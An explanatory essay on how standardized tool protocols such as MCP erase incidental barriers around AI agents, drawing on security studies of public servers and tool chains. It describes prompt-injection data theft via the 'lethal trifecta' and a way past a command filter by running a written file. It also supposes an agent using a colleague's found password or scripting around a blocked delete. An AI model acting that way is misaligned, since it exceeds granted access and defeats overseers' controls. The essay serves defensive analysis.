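# How standardized tool protocols remove friction that once incidentally contained AI agents

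## Agents, tool protocols and accidental barriers

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, in which the model reads a task, requests an action on another computer system, reads the result and continues. What an agent can do, good or bad, depends on which systems it can reach. Most agents used to reach only a few, partly for reasons unrelated to safety. Every online service had its own technical interface, login and sign-up form, and somebody had to deal with each of them before an agent could use the service. Common tool protocols, shared rules that let any compliant agent application use any compliant tool, remove much of that work. Developers adopt them because they make agents more useful, but they also let an agent that goes wrong reach more systems.

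### Tools, tokens and consent

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that a program offers it under a name and a description, such as "search email" or "create calendar event". When the model's output requests a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. A long job may take dozens of these rounds. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Olvera (2025) had Anthropic's assistant Claude go through hundreds of emails and build a spreadsheet of recent Nobel Prize winners. Claude finished the job, catching some of its own errors and missing others.

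Most tools rely on an API, or application programming interface, which is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A person adds a dinner to an online calendar by clicking on a page, while a program sends the calendar's API a message in the format its makers chose. The makers of another calendar probably chose a different format.

The service also has to identify whose calendar it is. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application part of their access without sharing a password, which would expose the whole account. The user clicks "connect" in the agent application and signs in on the service's own page in the browser, so the application never receives the password. A consent screen then lists the permissions the application is requesting, such as "read your email" and "send email on your behalf", and the user approves or refuses. If the user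 approves, the service issues an access token, a string of data that lets whoever presents it perform the actions listed in the token's scope. If the scope covers only reading mail, the service will reject a request to send it, whatever the model has produced. The user makes this choice once, usually in a few seconds, and the application may keep using the access for months.

### One exchange, step by step

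The most widely used tool protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. In its vocabulary the host is the application that runs the model and connects it to tools, and a server is a program that offers tools to a host. Inside the host, a small component called a client looks after the connection to each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. The editor might connect to one server that runs on the machines of Sentry, an error-tracking company, and to another that reads files on the user's own computer. With a weather server, a full exchange goes like this:

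1. The user or an administrator adds the server to the host, passing through a consent screen if the server gives access to somebody's account. The host creates a client for it.
2. The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it takes. One of them is `weather_current`, which needs a location and accepts a choice of units.
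3. The host does the same with every other connected server and merges all the tools into one list for the model.
4. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model matches the question to a description in the list and outputs a request for `weather_current` with the location filled in. No programmer wrote a rule that links the question to the tool.
5. The client passes the request on as a `tools/call` message. The server runs the tool and returns a line of text: 68°F, partly cloudy. The host adds that line to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or requests another tool.

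The host determines whether a person can intervene between the fourth and fifth steps. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them automatically. It adds that a human should always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, weaker than "must", and the document leaves the user interface design to the host's developer.

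When a tool rejects its input, the server returns an explanation. The specification gives the example of a message saying that a departure date must be in the future. A conventional script that sent a wrong date would probably have stopped at this error, but a model can use the explanation to correct its input and try again.

The design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) state that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces this. The model is not restricted in the same way, because results from all the servers can end up in one context.

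Before the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, client and server opened with a handshake to exchange version numbers and supported features, and the server could then assign the connection a session ID. Later requests in that session had to go to the same machine or to one that shared its records. The revision removed both the handshake and the session ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own version and client details, so any copy of the server can answer it. A host can also reuse a tool list for a stated time (five minutes in the documentation's examples) before requesting it again.

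These changes don't alter what the model reads in the exchange above, but they make servers cheaper to run for large numbers of users. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the old session requirement as a main obstacle to large deployments. One change also helps with control, because requests sent over the web now name the method and the tool in a header, which intermediaries can read without opening the rest of the message. A gateway, a program between agents and tools that checks, logs or blocks each call, can therefore refuse calls to a particular tool by reading only the header.

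### How MCP spread

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces MCP to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed it to Justin Spahr-Summers, a fellow engineer at Anthropic. According to Olvera, it was originally meant to let Claude's desktop application connect to local files and simple tools, and a system for verifying who could access which account came later. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python components, told her that the developers "could have been more deliberate" about that system. Support for remote servers and authorization arrived in March 2025, the same month OpenAI adopted the protocol. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Maintainers from several companies now steer MCP, and they must wait at least twelve months after marking a feature as obsolete before removing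 it. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, is a companion protocol for messages between agents.

Adoption of MCP has been fast by every available measure, though the measures are rough. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, the ready-made code programmers use to build hosts and servers, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that by late November, downloads over thirty days had passed 700 million, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Automated systems download the same kit again each time they rebuild a program, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people or agents use MCP.

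Counts of actual calls measure use more directly. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August. It gives no absolute number, and OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's connections to outside tools at the time, so the January base may have been small. Agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries at Honeycomb, whose product lets engineers query data about their running software, according to a statement from its director of AI strategy in the July release notes.

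### Reach, and the barriers around it

An agent's reach is the set of systems and actions available to it in one session. An agent that can read a calendar has less reach than one that can also delete events from it. In an ordinary case described by the Agentic AI Foundation, a user asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, and ChatGPT accesses a calendar, Slack messages, email and Google Drive documents.

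The barriers that limit what an agent can reach are either deliberate or incidental. People build and maintain deliberate barriers for that purpose, like the childproof cap on a medicine bottle. Incidental barriers have the same effect unintentionally, like a high kitchen shelf that keeps a toddler away from the biscuits. The shelf may work as well as the cap for years, but nobody tests it as a safety device, and when the family buys a step stool to change the light bulbs, nobody thinks about the toddler using it to reach the shelf.

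Four incidental barriers have stood around agents:

- Integration work: somebody had to write and maintain code for each service before an agent could use it. With many applications and many services, the number of pairs to connect grows quickly.
- Separate logins: the user had to sign in to each service and approve access to it. Companies can now have an administrator approve a connection once for all staff.
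- Sign-up and payment: an agent without an account or a means of paying could not start using a new service by itself.
- Incompatible interfaces: two systems might both be available to an agent and still fail to work together, because their formats or sign-in methods differed.

Some of these barriers are partly deliberate and partly incidental. A password is meant to keep strangers out, but it was the need for twenty passwords for twenty services that slowed agents down, and that need is an accident of how the services developed. Sign-up forms are also mixed, since some include checks meant to keep automated programs out.

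Some accidental barriers remain. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the revised protocol let MCP servers connect "without workarounds" to company sign-in systems such as Microsoft's Entra. In August, InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reported that Claude, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor could not yet connect to Microsoft's own hosted MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. Entra supported neither of the two methods by which such applications register themselves with a sign-in system. While it lasted, this mismatch kept those applications' agents from using the server to reach any company's code, including agents the companies wanted there.

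People set out to remove these barriers because of the extra work they created. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) described models as "trapped behind information silos" and said that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. That accurately describes a nuisance for users, but the same barriers also contained agents.

### Three ways for an agent to misbehave

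An agent misbehaves when it acts against the wishes of its user or of the organization that operates it. It may have been hijacked by an attacker, made a mistake, or chosen an improper way to finish its task. The cause matters because a barrier that stops a mistake may do little against an agent that is looking for a way past it.

Attackers usually hijack agents by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all reach the model as text in one context, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. The attacker needs no access to the user's accounts, because the agent already has it. A hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox can succeed only if the agent is able to send email.

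Models are also treating more outside text as guidance. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes a public beta in which a server can supply "skills" (written instructions for multi-step work) along with its tools. Skills update with the server, and the user doesn't have to install anything. This is convenient, but it also means the user may never have read them.

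An agent can cause harm by mistake, with no adversary involved. When Olvera asked Claude to schedule a dinner with colleagues, it got the start time wrong twice. That kind of error does little harm in a calendar but could do a lot in a payment system. Incidental barriers work fairly well against mistakes, though haphazardly. An agent that has confused two customers cannot refund the wrong one if nobody has connected it to the payment service, and its confusion gives it no reason to look for another way to issue the refund.

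An agent that chooses an improper way to finish its task is harder to contain, because getting past obstacles becomes part of the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to publish a report, the publishing system rejects the agent's token, and the agent finds a colleague's password in a shared file and uses that. If an integration is missing, a capable agent may be able to write the code in a few minutes, while a programmer would need an afternoon. A hijacked agent can also get past obstacles if the attacker's instructions point to a route and the agent has the skill to follow it.

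Under least privilege, an old rule of computer security, a program should get only the access its current task needs. The rule applies to all three cases because it does not depend on why the agent went wrong. An agent preparing for a meeting would get permission to read the calendar and a few documents, but not to send or delete anything. MCP allows a server to list only the tools that the scope of the caller's token permits, so an agent with a narrowly scoped token need not see the rest.

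Incidental barriers used to enforce a crude version of the same rule, since agents lacked most of the access they did not need because nobody had connected it. Applying the rule deliberately is hard. Jason Keirstead, a security strategist at the company Simbian, told Olvera that setting up an account for an agent is very different from setting one up for a bot that does the same thing every day. An administrator can list the bot's needs in advance but has to guess the agent's, because its next call depends on what it has just read. If the agent gets too little access, a task fails at once, but excess access may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

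## How integration costs limited reach, and what a common protocol changes

Most of the systems that agents could not reach were not worth connecting. A person or company connects an agent to a system only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the work of programming, setup and upkeep. If a connection takes two days of a programmer's time, people connect the agent only to the few services where it will save them more than two days.

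That comparison ignores the danger of a connection. Let h be the connection's expected harm, which is the probability that a misbehaving agent will misuse it, multiplied by the resulting damage. A careful user would make the connection only if v is greater than c + h. Few people estimate h, and while c was high they seldom needed to, because c alone ruled out most connections, including dangerous ones. As c approaches zero, h becomes the main reason to refuse a connection, so someone has to estimate it.

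### Protection by cost in privacy law

Legal scholars worked out this idea for privacy before there were AI agents to contain. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) argued that much of people's privacy comes from how hard it is to invade, and only part of it from law. He distinguished explicit structural constraints, which are deliberate barriers such as fences, from latent structural constraints, which are incidental costs that exist only because of the current state of technology.

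One of his examples is the paper court file. Public court records can contain social security numbers and financial details, but finding them meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading through possibly thousands of pages. That was too much work to do routinely, which protected most people until searchable records appeared on public websites.

In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court gave legal weight to the effort of gathering scattered records in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. Journalists wanted any rap sheet, or summary of a criminal history, that the FBI held on a man named Charles Medico. They argued that the events in it were already public, so he had almost no privacy left. The Court disagreed because it saw a vast difference between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized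 summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The government could therefore withhold the rap sheet to protect what the Court called its "practical obscurity". Because the FBI had already collected the records, the effort of searching no longer protected Medico, and the Court in effect replaced that protection with a legal one.

An agent with many connections resembles that clearinghouse. The user could always open the mail, calendar and customer records one by one, but an agent can go through all of them in a single session.

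The comparison breaks down because the snoop in the records office had to do the searching, whereas the work of integration falls on users and developers, who mean no harm. An attacker who hijacks an agent by prompt injection does none of this work and can use whatever the user has connected. (An agent that writes its own integrations does have to do the work, though it may take a capable agent little effort.) A high integration cost c therefore protects people mainly by discouraging them from connecting tools they would find useful.

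### Strong while it lasts

A barrier of this kind can be stronger than a rule while it lasts. Surden compares a speed limit, which drivers can break if they accept the risk of a fine, with a car whose computer will not let it go faster than 100 miles per hour. A missing integration is like the car's computer. An agent with no connection to the payroll system cannot pay anyone. But such barriers tend to disappear all at once. Surden's example in 2007 was the radio tag that shops were beginning to attach to goods. A briefcase keeps its contents private only until they carry tags that a stranger can read from several feet away.

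Nobody is in charge of such a barrier, either. An administrator can look up a firewall rule, find out who requested it and read a log of the connections it has blocked. A missing integration leaves no log, because no agent attempts the calls it prevents, and a security team can't test it the way it tests a login page. When the barrier disappears, the company notices a new feature. Surden thinks policymakers overlook these losses for a similar reason: they have little cause to ask what keeps unwanted behaviour down while it is working, and the protection has often gone by the time the public debate starts.

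Integration costs also blocked useful applications along with harmful ones. The two days of programming that kept a hijacked agent out of a small firm's accounts also kept the bookkeeper from using an agent to match receipts. Surden therefore recommends that policymakers identify which cost a new technology lowers, which unwanted behaviour that cost was limiting, and what else could limit it without blocking useful applications. He does not recommend restoring every lost cost. As a rule of thumb, he says society should prevent only the behaviour it knows to be undesirable. This is harder to apply to agents than to radio tags. Office agents routinely send email, but a hijacked agent can leak a document the same way, so a rule against one type of action would often block both uses.

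Some engineers add friction deliberately. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects several examples. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends all trading messages through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays each one by 350 microseconds to counter the advantage of high-frequency traders. The iPhone allows four wrong passcodes, then imposes a wait of one minute after the fifth and one hour after the ninth. The designers could make both delays long enough to be effective but short enough to be bearable. IEX could have produced its delay more cheaply in software, but outsiders can inspect a cable, and the exchange cannot shorten it by changing code.

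Ohm and Frankle address Surden's problem. They suggest that when a technology makes it easier to invade privacy, regulators could require a delay that restores the old difficulty. For facial recognition, they imagine a "server on Mars", a compulsory wait of minutes or hours for an answer.

The equivalent for agents might be a day's wait before a new connection becomes active. Delay alone would do less here than it does on a phone. The iPhone's waits add up over thousands of guesses, while a hijacked agent may need only one call to forward an inbox, and a day's wait would not deter it. The wait would help if someone reviewed the connection during that day. Someone would also have to defend the policy, since high-frequency traders call IEX's delay unfair and users would have complaints too.

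### From M × N to M + N

Without a standard, programmers have to connect each agent application to each service separately, so M applications and N services need up to M × N custom integrations. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes this as the problem MCP was designed to solve. With a standard, each application needs one adapter (its client component) and each service needs one (its server), so M + N adapters cover every pair. For 10 applications and 200 services, that means 210 adapters instead of up to 2,000 integrations. Adding an eleventh application takes one more adapter instead of up to 200 more integrations.

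A common protocol saves no work for a single application. Connecting it to 200 services takes 200 custom integrations without the protocol and 201 adapters with it, one for the application and one for each service. The protocol saves work when several applications use the same services, because every compliant host can use a server written for one of them. This gives a service's maker a reason to write a server even if no single host would have justified the work.

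Developers built far fewer than all 2,000 integrations. They built the pairs for which v was greater than c, mostly those joining popular applications to popular services. Suppose they built 300. Once the 210 adapters exist, the other 1,700 pairs also become available, although nobody decided that any particular one was a good idea. Each user then only has to add the server to the host and sign in.

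A common interface can keep some checkpoints. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, gave a model a standard way to call outside services. As Li and colleagues recount, OpenAI put every plugin through automated and human checks before listing it in the store, and a plugin's code ran on its provider's machines. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024 after few developers and users had adopted them, partly because writing one required programming skill. MCP has no mandatory review. People typically install servers directly from public code repositories, and some of those servers run on the user's computer with the user's access. A directory can set conditions for listing a server, but a user who knows the server's address can often add it without using a directory.

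### One user with twenty services

An imaginary office worker uses 20 online services and sets up a connection to each one if it will save more time in a year than it takes to set up. The table gives the result for three setup times.

| Cost of one connection | Services connected | Services added at this cost | Hours each would save per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working days (16 hours) | 3 | Email, calendar, shared documents | 30 to 60 |
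| Two hours | 11 | Workplace chat, project tracker, customer database, accounting program, code repository, notes, video meetings, travel booking | 3 to 15 |
| Five minutes | 19 | Bank, payroll portal, health insurer, tax account, backup storage, domain registrar, photo archive, electricity supplier | 0.25 to 1.5 |

The twentieth service, an old hobby forum, stays unconnected because connecting it would save only two minutes a year. Connecting the first three services takes 48 hours of work at two days each, while connecting all 19 takes 95 minutes at five minutes each.

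The worker seldom uses the services in the bottom row, so connecting them saves the least time, yet several could do serious damage in the wrong hands. The worker might hesitate to connect the bank but may more readily approve the domain registrar, the company through which the worker holds a web address. Anyone who controls that account can redirect the website and its email. Suppose connecting the registrar saves half an hour a year and carries a 1-in-500 yearly chance of an incident that takes 500 hours to repair. The expected harm is one hour a year, which is more than the time saved, so the worker should refuse the connection. If making the connection took two days, the worker would have left the registrar unconnected without considering the harm.

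The accounting program, by contrast, would be worth connecting. It would save eight hours a year, so even with the same expected harm of one hour, the worker would be almost seven hours better off after five minutes' setup. The effort that integration once required prevented this useful connection too. It also limited how many services could interact in one session, which matters because some tools that are fairly safe alone are dangerous in combination.

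### Making servers and finding them

Tools have also become easier to supply. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that turning an existing database, cloud service or shell into an MCP server takes little work. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, so a server that exposes one lets its callers do almost anything that the account running it can do on that machine. Adding one server to a directory may therefore give an agent access to something as limited as a weather forecast or as broad as an entire computer.

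Padilla attributes the weak security of many servers to MCP's having first run on the user's own machine, where the operating system already keeps programs apart. When remote servers were introduced, the development kits did not require a login by default. A developer can create an MCP web server with a one-line command, put it on a hosting platform such as Vercel or Hugging Face Spaces, and get a public address without setting up a login. Padilla compares this with early versions of the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which also accepted network connections from anyone by default.

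An agent also needs to know that a server exists. Usually a person chooses the server from a directory or pastes in its address. According to Model Context Protocol's roadmap from early 2026, registries and crawlers had no standard way to learn what a server does without connecting to it. A working group has since been developing "server cards", published descriptions that would fill this gap, and the updated roadmap lists that work as still in progress.

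Another proposal would let agents find MCP servers themselves. In *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, Serra (2026) suggests that a website announce its server either at a fixed path on the site or in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. An agent asked to order from a shop could then find the shop's server by checking the shop's domain. The proposal was an individual's draft, due to expire in September 2026, and has no standing as a standard. Finding a server does not give an agent permission to use it, so automatic discovery would matter most for servers that require no login.

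Once a user has connected a server, getting more tools from it takes almost no effort. A tool that the server's maker adds later can appear the next time the host refreshes its tool list. If the access token's scope already covers the new tool, the user may never have to make another decision.

### Tunnels into private networks

Companies keep many of their most sensitive systems on private networks behind a firewall, a filter that refuses connections from outside, including those from an agent running on an AI company's computers. To let the agent in, the customer used to have to give the internal system a public address, open the firewall to the AI company, or extend the private network with a VPN (an encrypted link that makes a distant computer part of that network). Each option usually meant sending a request to a network team and waiting. Companies installed firewalls to keep out strangers,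 but the paperwork for getting past them incidentally held back the companies' own agents too.

MCP tunnels remove much of that work. Anthropic launched them in May 2026 (InfoQ, 2026), and its *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists internal databases, private APIs, knowledge bases and ticketing systems among the things agents can now call. Firewalls commonly let connections out more readily than in, so a small program inside the company's network opens a connection outward and keeps it open. The firewall therefore needs no new rule for incoming traffic. When Claude calls an internal server, the request travels back along that connection to a second program, the proxy, which checks that the destination is in a permitted range of private addresses and passes the request on.

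The design includes several deliberate barriers. Anthropic describes the tunnel addresses as accepting connections only from Claude. Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic, cannot read the contents. One of the organization's owners must set up the connection, and the organization can have at most ten active tunnels, though one tunnel can serve several internal servers. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, the organization must itself configure OAuth on each server, because the tunnel carries requests without signing in to anything. Many internal systems have little security of their own because their owners relied on the firewall. If such a system gets a tunnel and nobody adds a login, the agent can reach it with few checks in between. Tunnels are still a research preview, available from Anthropic on request.

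OpenAI's equivalent is a tunnel that lets a developer connect a server on a laptop to ChatGPT without waiting for a VPN or a firewall change. In *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, Kurylenko (2026) observes that the servers teams care about most are often those they least want on the internet, and argues that the tunnel makes the network boundary explicit and leaves it in place. The customer runs the tunnel program inside the network, can read its source code, and decides which servers it may contact. An extension called Harpoon does the same for APIs that have no MCP server, with a list of approved targets and limits on methods and response size.

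He is right that one tunnel gives an agent less access than a VPN would, since a VPN can open a whole network. But a company that would have set up one VPN connection after a month of discussion may set up a dozen tunneled servers in an afternoon. Narrower connections reduce an agent's reach only if people don't add enough of them to offset the difference. The month of discussion also gave a network engineer a chance to ask why an agent needed the payroll database.

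### What a scan of public servers found

Padilla's study gives an idea of which MCP servers people have made reachable on the open internet. On four days in July 2026, Padilla collected possible server addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, code repositories, MCP directories and databases of internet scans. A program sent each address the opening handshake that MCP still used at the time, and confirmed 640 different live servers from the valid replies. A second program ran security tests on 414 of them, such as calling a tool with input meant to trick the server into running a command.

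Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. The paper at one point calls these servers unauthenticated, which overstates the result, because some required an API key or a fixed token, which works like a password for programs. Many of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess. In the third run, which measured open access better, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use tools without any credential. That share is probably too high for public servers in general, because the count left out servers that demanded a login before answering the handshake. Padilla also cites an earlier scan of 7,973 servers, most of which lacked OAuth too.

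The most alarming figure is the 687 tools for running shell commands that Padilla describes as open to anyone. The count relies on the tools' names (such as "bash_execute"), descriptions and input specifications, and one server can offer several such tools, so the number of computers a stranger could have taken over is uncertain. The 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla checked by hand and reported to maintainers are firmer evidence.

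One of them shows how a single tool can give a caller much more reach than its description suggests. A document-processing server called epwforge had a tool that fetched any web address it was given. Padilla gave it the internal address where programs on Amazon's cloud get their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request, so Padilla concluded that the server could reach that address. The test did not retrieve any credentials, so their exposure is inferred from the timing. The fix was to restrict the tool to a list of approved sites.

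Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Some were probably temporary copies or experiments, and a developer who puts up a server for a weekend is unlikely to review its security. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical had disappeared. The number of confirmed servers also rose from 140 to 464 in the three days between the second and third runs, so the totals can't be used to estimate how fast the supply is growing.

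The study assumes an attacker who calls servers directly, without an agent, and it excludes servers running on users' own machines. It still puts a lower limit on c. An agent that can send web requests and has the address of one of those 106 servers needs almost no work to connect.

### Has reach per agent grown?

More servers do not necessarily mean more reach for any particular agent. An agent connected to a calendar and an inbox has the same two connections whether the directory lists 50 servers or the 950 that Anthropic reported in July 2026. Download and tool-call counts have the same limitation. Total calls are the product of the number of users, the average number of services each has connected, and the average number of calls to each service. Only the number of services per user measures reach, and the published totals do not separate it out. The 98-fold rise in ChatGPT's tool calls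 between January and August could have come from 14 times as many users, each making seven times as many calls to the same services.

The case for growth is therefore indirect but reasonable. Tunnels let hosted agents call systems they previously could not reach without network changes, and an administrator can now connect a service for employees who would never have bothered to connect it themselves. The cost model also suggests that people will connect more when connecting is easier.

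Other limits may slow this down. A long list of tool descriptions uses up context and money, so developers have a reason to keep it short. That limit is also incidental, and it is weakening. Li and colleagues point out that the newer skills format loads instructions only when a task needs them, which makes a large library cheaper to keep available.

The companies that run the hosts can best measure reach. Anthropic already gives developers of listed servers a dashboard showing usage by product. Similar records, grouped by user instead of by server, would show how many services are connected in a typical session and how many of them let the agent send, pay or delete. If the number of services per session had stayed at two or three since 2024, easier connections would mostly have brought in new users.

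## What happens when tools are combined in one session

The number of services in a session matters because an agent can use what one tool returns as input for another. Connecting a fourth service to an agent adds everything that service can do, plus every way of combining it with the first three. Some of those combinations are why people want agents, but others let an attacker do things that no single tool allows.

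### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described the best-known dangerous combination. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, reads untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written), and can send data out. People easily overlook how little the last condition requires. An agent can send data out by putting it in the web address of an image that a tool loads or a link that the user clicks.

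By mid-2025 researchers had demonstrated such thefts in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The makers usually fixed the flaws quickly by blocking the route through which data could leave, which a company can do when it controls the tools in its product. Willison complains that MCP "encourages users to mix and match tools from different sources". When users combine the tools themselves, no vendor can block that route.

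Reviewing servers one at a time does not solve this. Claude's directory has 950 servers, so checking every pair would take more than 450,000 reviews, and those could still miss a trifecta spread over three servers.

A single server can also supply the whole trifecta. The official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, could read public issue reports (which anyone can file), read private code, and publish proposed changes. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes an attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent to copy data out of private ones. It gives chains of individually harmless tools their own threat category. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, identifies the trifecta in OpenClaw, an agent that reached hundreds of thousands of deployments within weeks in late 2025,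 and concludes that better prompts alone cannot fully fix the problem.

### A search tool, a file reader and a mail tool

Suppose a user wants an agent to research a supplier on the web, compare what it finds with some notes, and email a summary to a colleague. The agent needs a search tool that returns web pages, a file reader that opens documents on the user's computer, and a mail tool that sends messages.

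Each tool is fairly harmless alone. A web page with hidden instructions can spoil the answer to a search, but an agent that can only search has no documents to steal. The file reader has access to private documents and no way to send them anywhere. The mail tool can send only what the user has typed into the conversation. Pairs are riskier:

- Search and mail: an attacker's web page could make the agent send messages in the user's name, though the agent has little private material to put in them.
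- File reader and mail: the agent might send the wrong document by mistake. An attacker can steer it only by getting a file onto the user's computer.
- Search and file reader: a web page could make the agent open private documents, but there seems to be no way to get them out.

The last pair can still leak private data if the search tool will fetch any web address. The agent can include private text in the address, and whoever runs the site can read it in the site's records. Whether two tools complete the trifecta depends on such details, which a user choosing tools from a directory is unlikely to know.

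An attacker doesn't need this kind of trick when the agent has all three tools. The agent reads a page containing hidden instructions, then follows them by opening a document and emailing it to the attacker. Each tool works as its maker intended. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses a similar case reported by the security company Snyk, in which one server fetches web pages and another converts files to a text format. Each action in that case looks valid on its own, and the harm is visible only in the combined record. A gateway that checks each call separately would detect only a search, a file being opened and an email.

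### Counting the chains

Suppose a session has r tools that read private data, u tools that bring in untrusted content, and e tools that can send data out. An attack of this kind needs one of each, so there are r × u × e possible chains. Doubling the number of tools of each kind multiplies the number of chains by eight, so going from two of each to four raises it from 8 to 64. A session that lacks any one kind has no chains, which is why splitting work between sessions can break all of them.

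Many tools belong to more than one kind. An inbox is private, yet anyone who knows the address can put text in it. The office worker who connected only email, calendar and shared documents, at two days' work each, already had the trifecta, because all three services hold private data, accept text from outsiders and can send something to other people. So r, u and e are each 3, which gives 27 chains. The effort of integration had limited what an attacker could take, but it had not prevented this kind of attack. When setup time fell to five minutes, the worker added 16 services. Even if those only held private data, the number of chains would rise to 19 × 3 × 3, or 171.

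The number of chains does not give the probability of an attack, because the chains share parts and a model that ignores a hidden instruction will probably ignore it whichever tools it has. Still, extra sources of untrusted content give attackers more places to plant instructions, extra private sources give them more to steal, and extra ways to send data out are harder to monitor. The same multiplication applies to useful work. The supplier summary needs one tool of each kind, so a user with three of each can ask for 27 versions of it.

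A mistake can happen with only two of the three kinds of tool, a private source and a way to send. A session with three of each has nine ways to send something to the wrong person, even without an attacker.

Some combinations make no sense, so the product is an upper limit. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, estimated how many pairs fit together. Their program asked a language model, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could supply something the second would use. A server with n tools has n × (n − 1) ordered pairs, so nine tools make 72 and 22 tools make 462. On a sample of 100 servers, the program rejected about 79% of the proposed links. If the share that remains, about a fifth, stays roughly constant as servers grow, the number of workable pairs still rises with the square of the number of tools.

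### Testing whether the combination matters

Zha and colleagues also ran the clearest test of whether harm depends on combining tools. They collected the code of 10,121 MCP servers, with 90,200 tools, between April and July 2025. Their program looked for weaknesses and produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved a chain of two or more tools. That figure is a share of reports, not of servers, and several reports may concern the same flaw.

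Analysts checked the 150 reports from the 100 sampled servers by trying to reproduce them on isolated machines. They reproduced 124, including 19 of the 20 chains. For each of those 19, they then returned to the same starting point and called only the last tool in the chain, trying several kinds of input. None of the harmful effects occurred. The numbers are small, and the 19 chains came from only nine servers, but the control is a good one because it changes only the earlier steps.

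One chain involved a tool that ran typed commands but blocked dangerous ones, such as deleting files. It checked the command itself but not the contents of any file the command would run. A second tool on the same server could write files, so an attacker could put a forbidden command in a file and ask the first tool to run that file. An agent could also find this route without an attacker. If it tries to delete files to finish its task and the command tool blocks it, writing a script is an obvious next step for a capable programmer.

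Another chain used a server that controls a web browser. One tool opened a page, another clicked a button on it, and a third uploaded a file. Together they could send a private file to an attacker's website. The maker first considered the report outside the project's security scope, which is understandable because browsers are meant to open pages, click buttons and upload files. About two weeks later, the maker changed how the server handled file uploads.

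The study covered only chains within one server. It also assumed that an attacker could get a model to call the tools, so it tested what the tools permit but did not measure how often a model would make those calls.

### A census of usable tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted tools that could take part in a chain across different servers. They gathered 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two directories and a public list, choosing only servers that a single command could install and start, and classified the tools in two stages.

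In the first stage, a language model read each tool's description and list of inputs, and proposed which of three roles the tool could play: bringing in outside text, reading private data, or sending data over the network. Three reviewers checked each proposal and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that looked risky based on their descriptions and inputs.

The second stage tested whether the tools worked. The researchers connected the servers to the code editor Cursor and had a program type a request for each tool by name. Where possible, they planted fake secrets and marked text to see whether a tool had read or sent them. A language model examined the logs, and the reviewers checked its conclusions. This process confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%). Of these tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190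 could send data out, with a few counted in more than one group.

The confirmed figure is probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed an account with an outside service that the researchers could not open, for instance because it required a credit card check or a company login. Other servers needed databases or desktop programs that were expensive to set up at scale. Some of the incidental barriers that hold back agents therefore also held back the researchers, but an employee who already has the account would not face the same obstacle.

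Multiplying the three groups gives about 37.6 million possible chains. No session would contain all those tools, but with so many combinations, an attacker depends little on any particular tool. Only two of the 370 servers offered tools for all three roles, and 359 offered tools for just one. Most chains therefore need tools from several makers, and a common protocol makes it easy to put those tools in one session.

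Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to two gaps in MCP's design. First, MCP does not isolate context from tools, so text from outside enters the same context the model uses to choose its next call. Second, it does not enforce least privilege, so a tool the user connected for one purpose stays available for any other.

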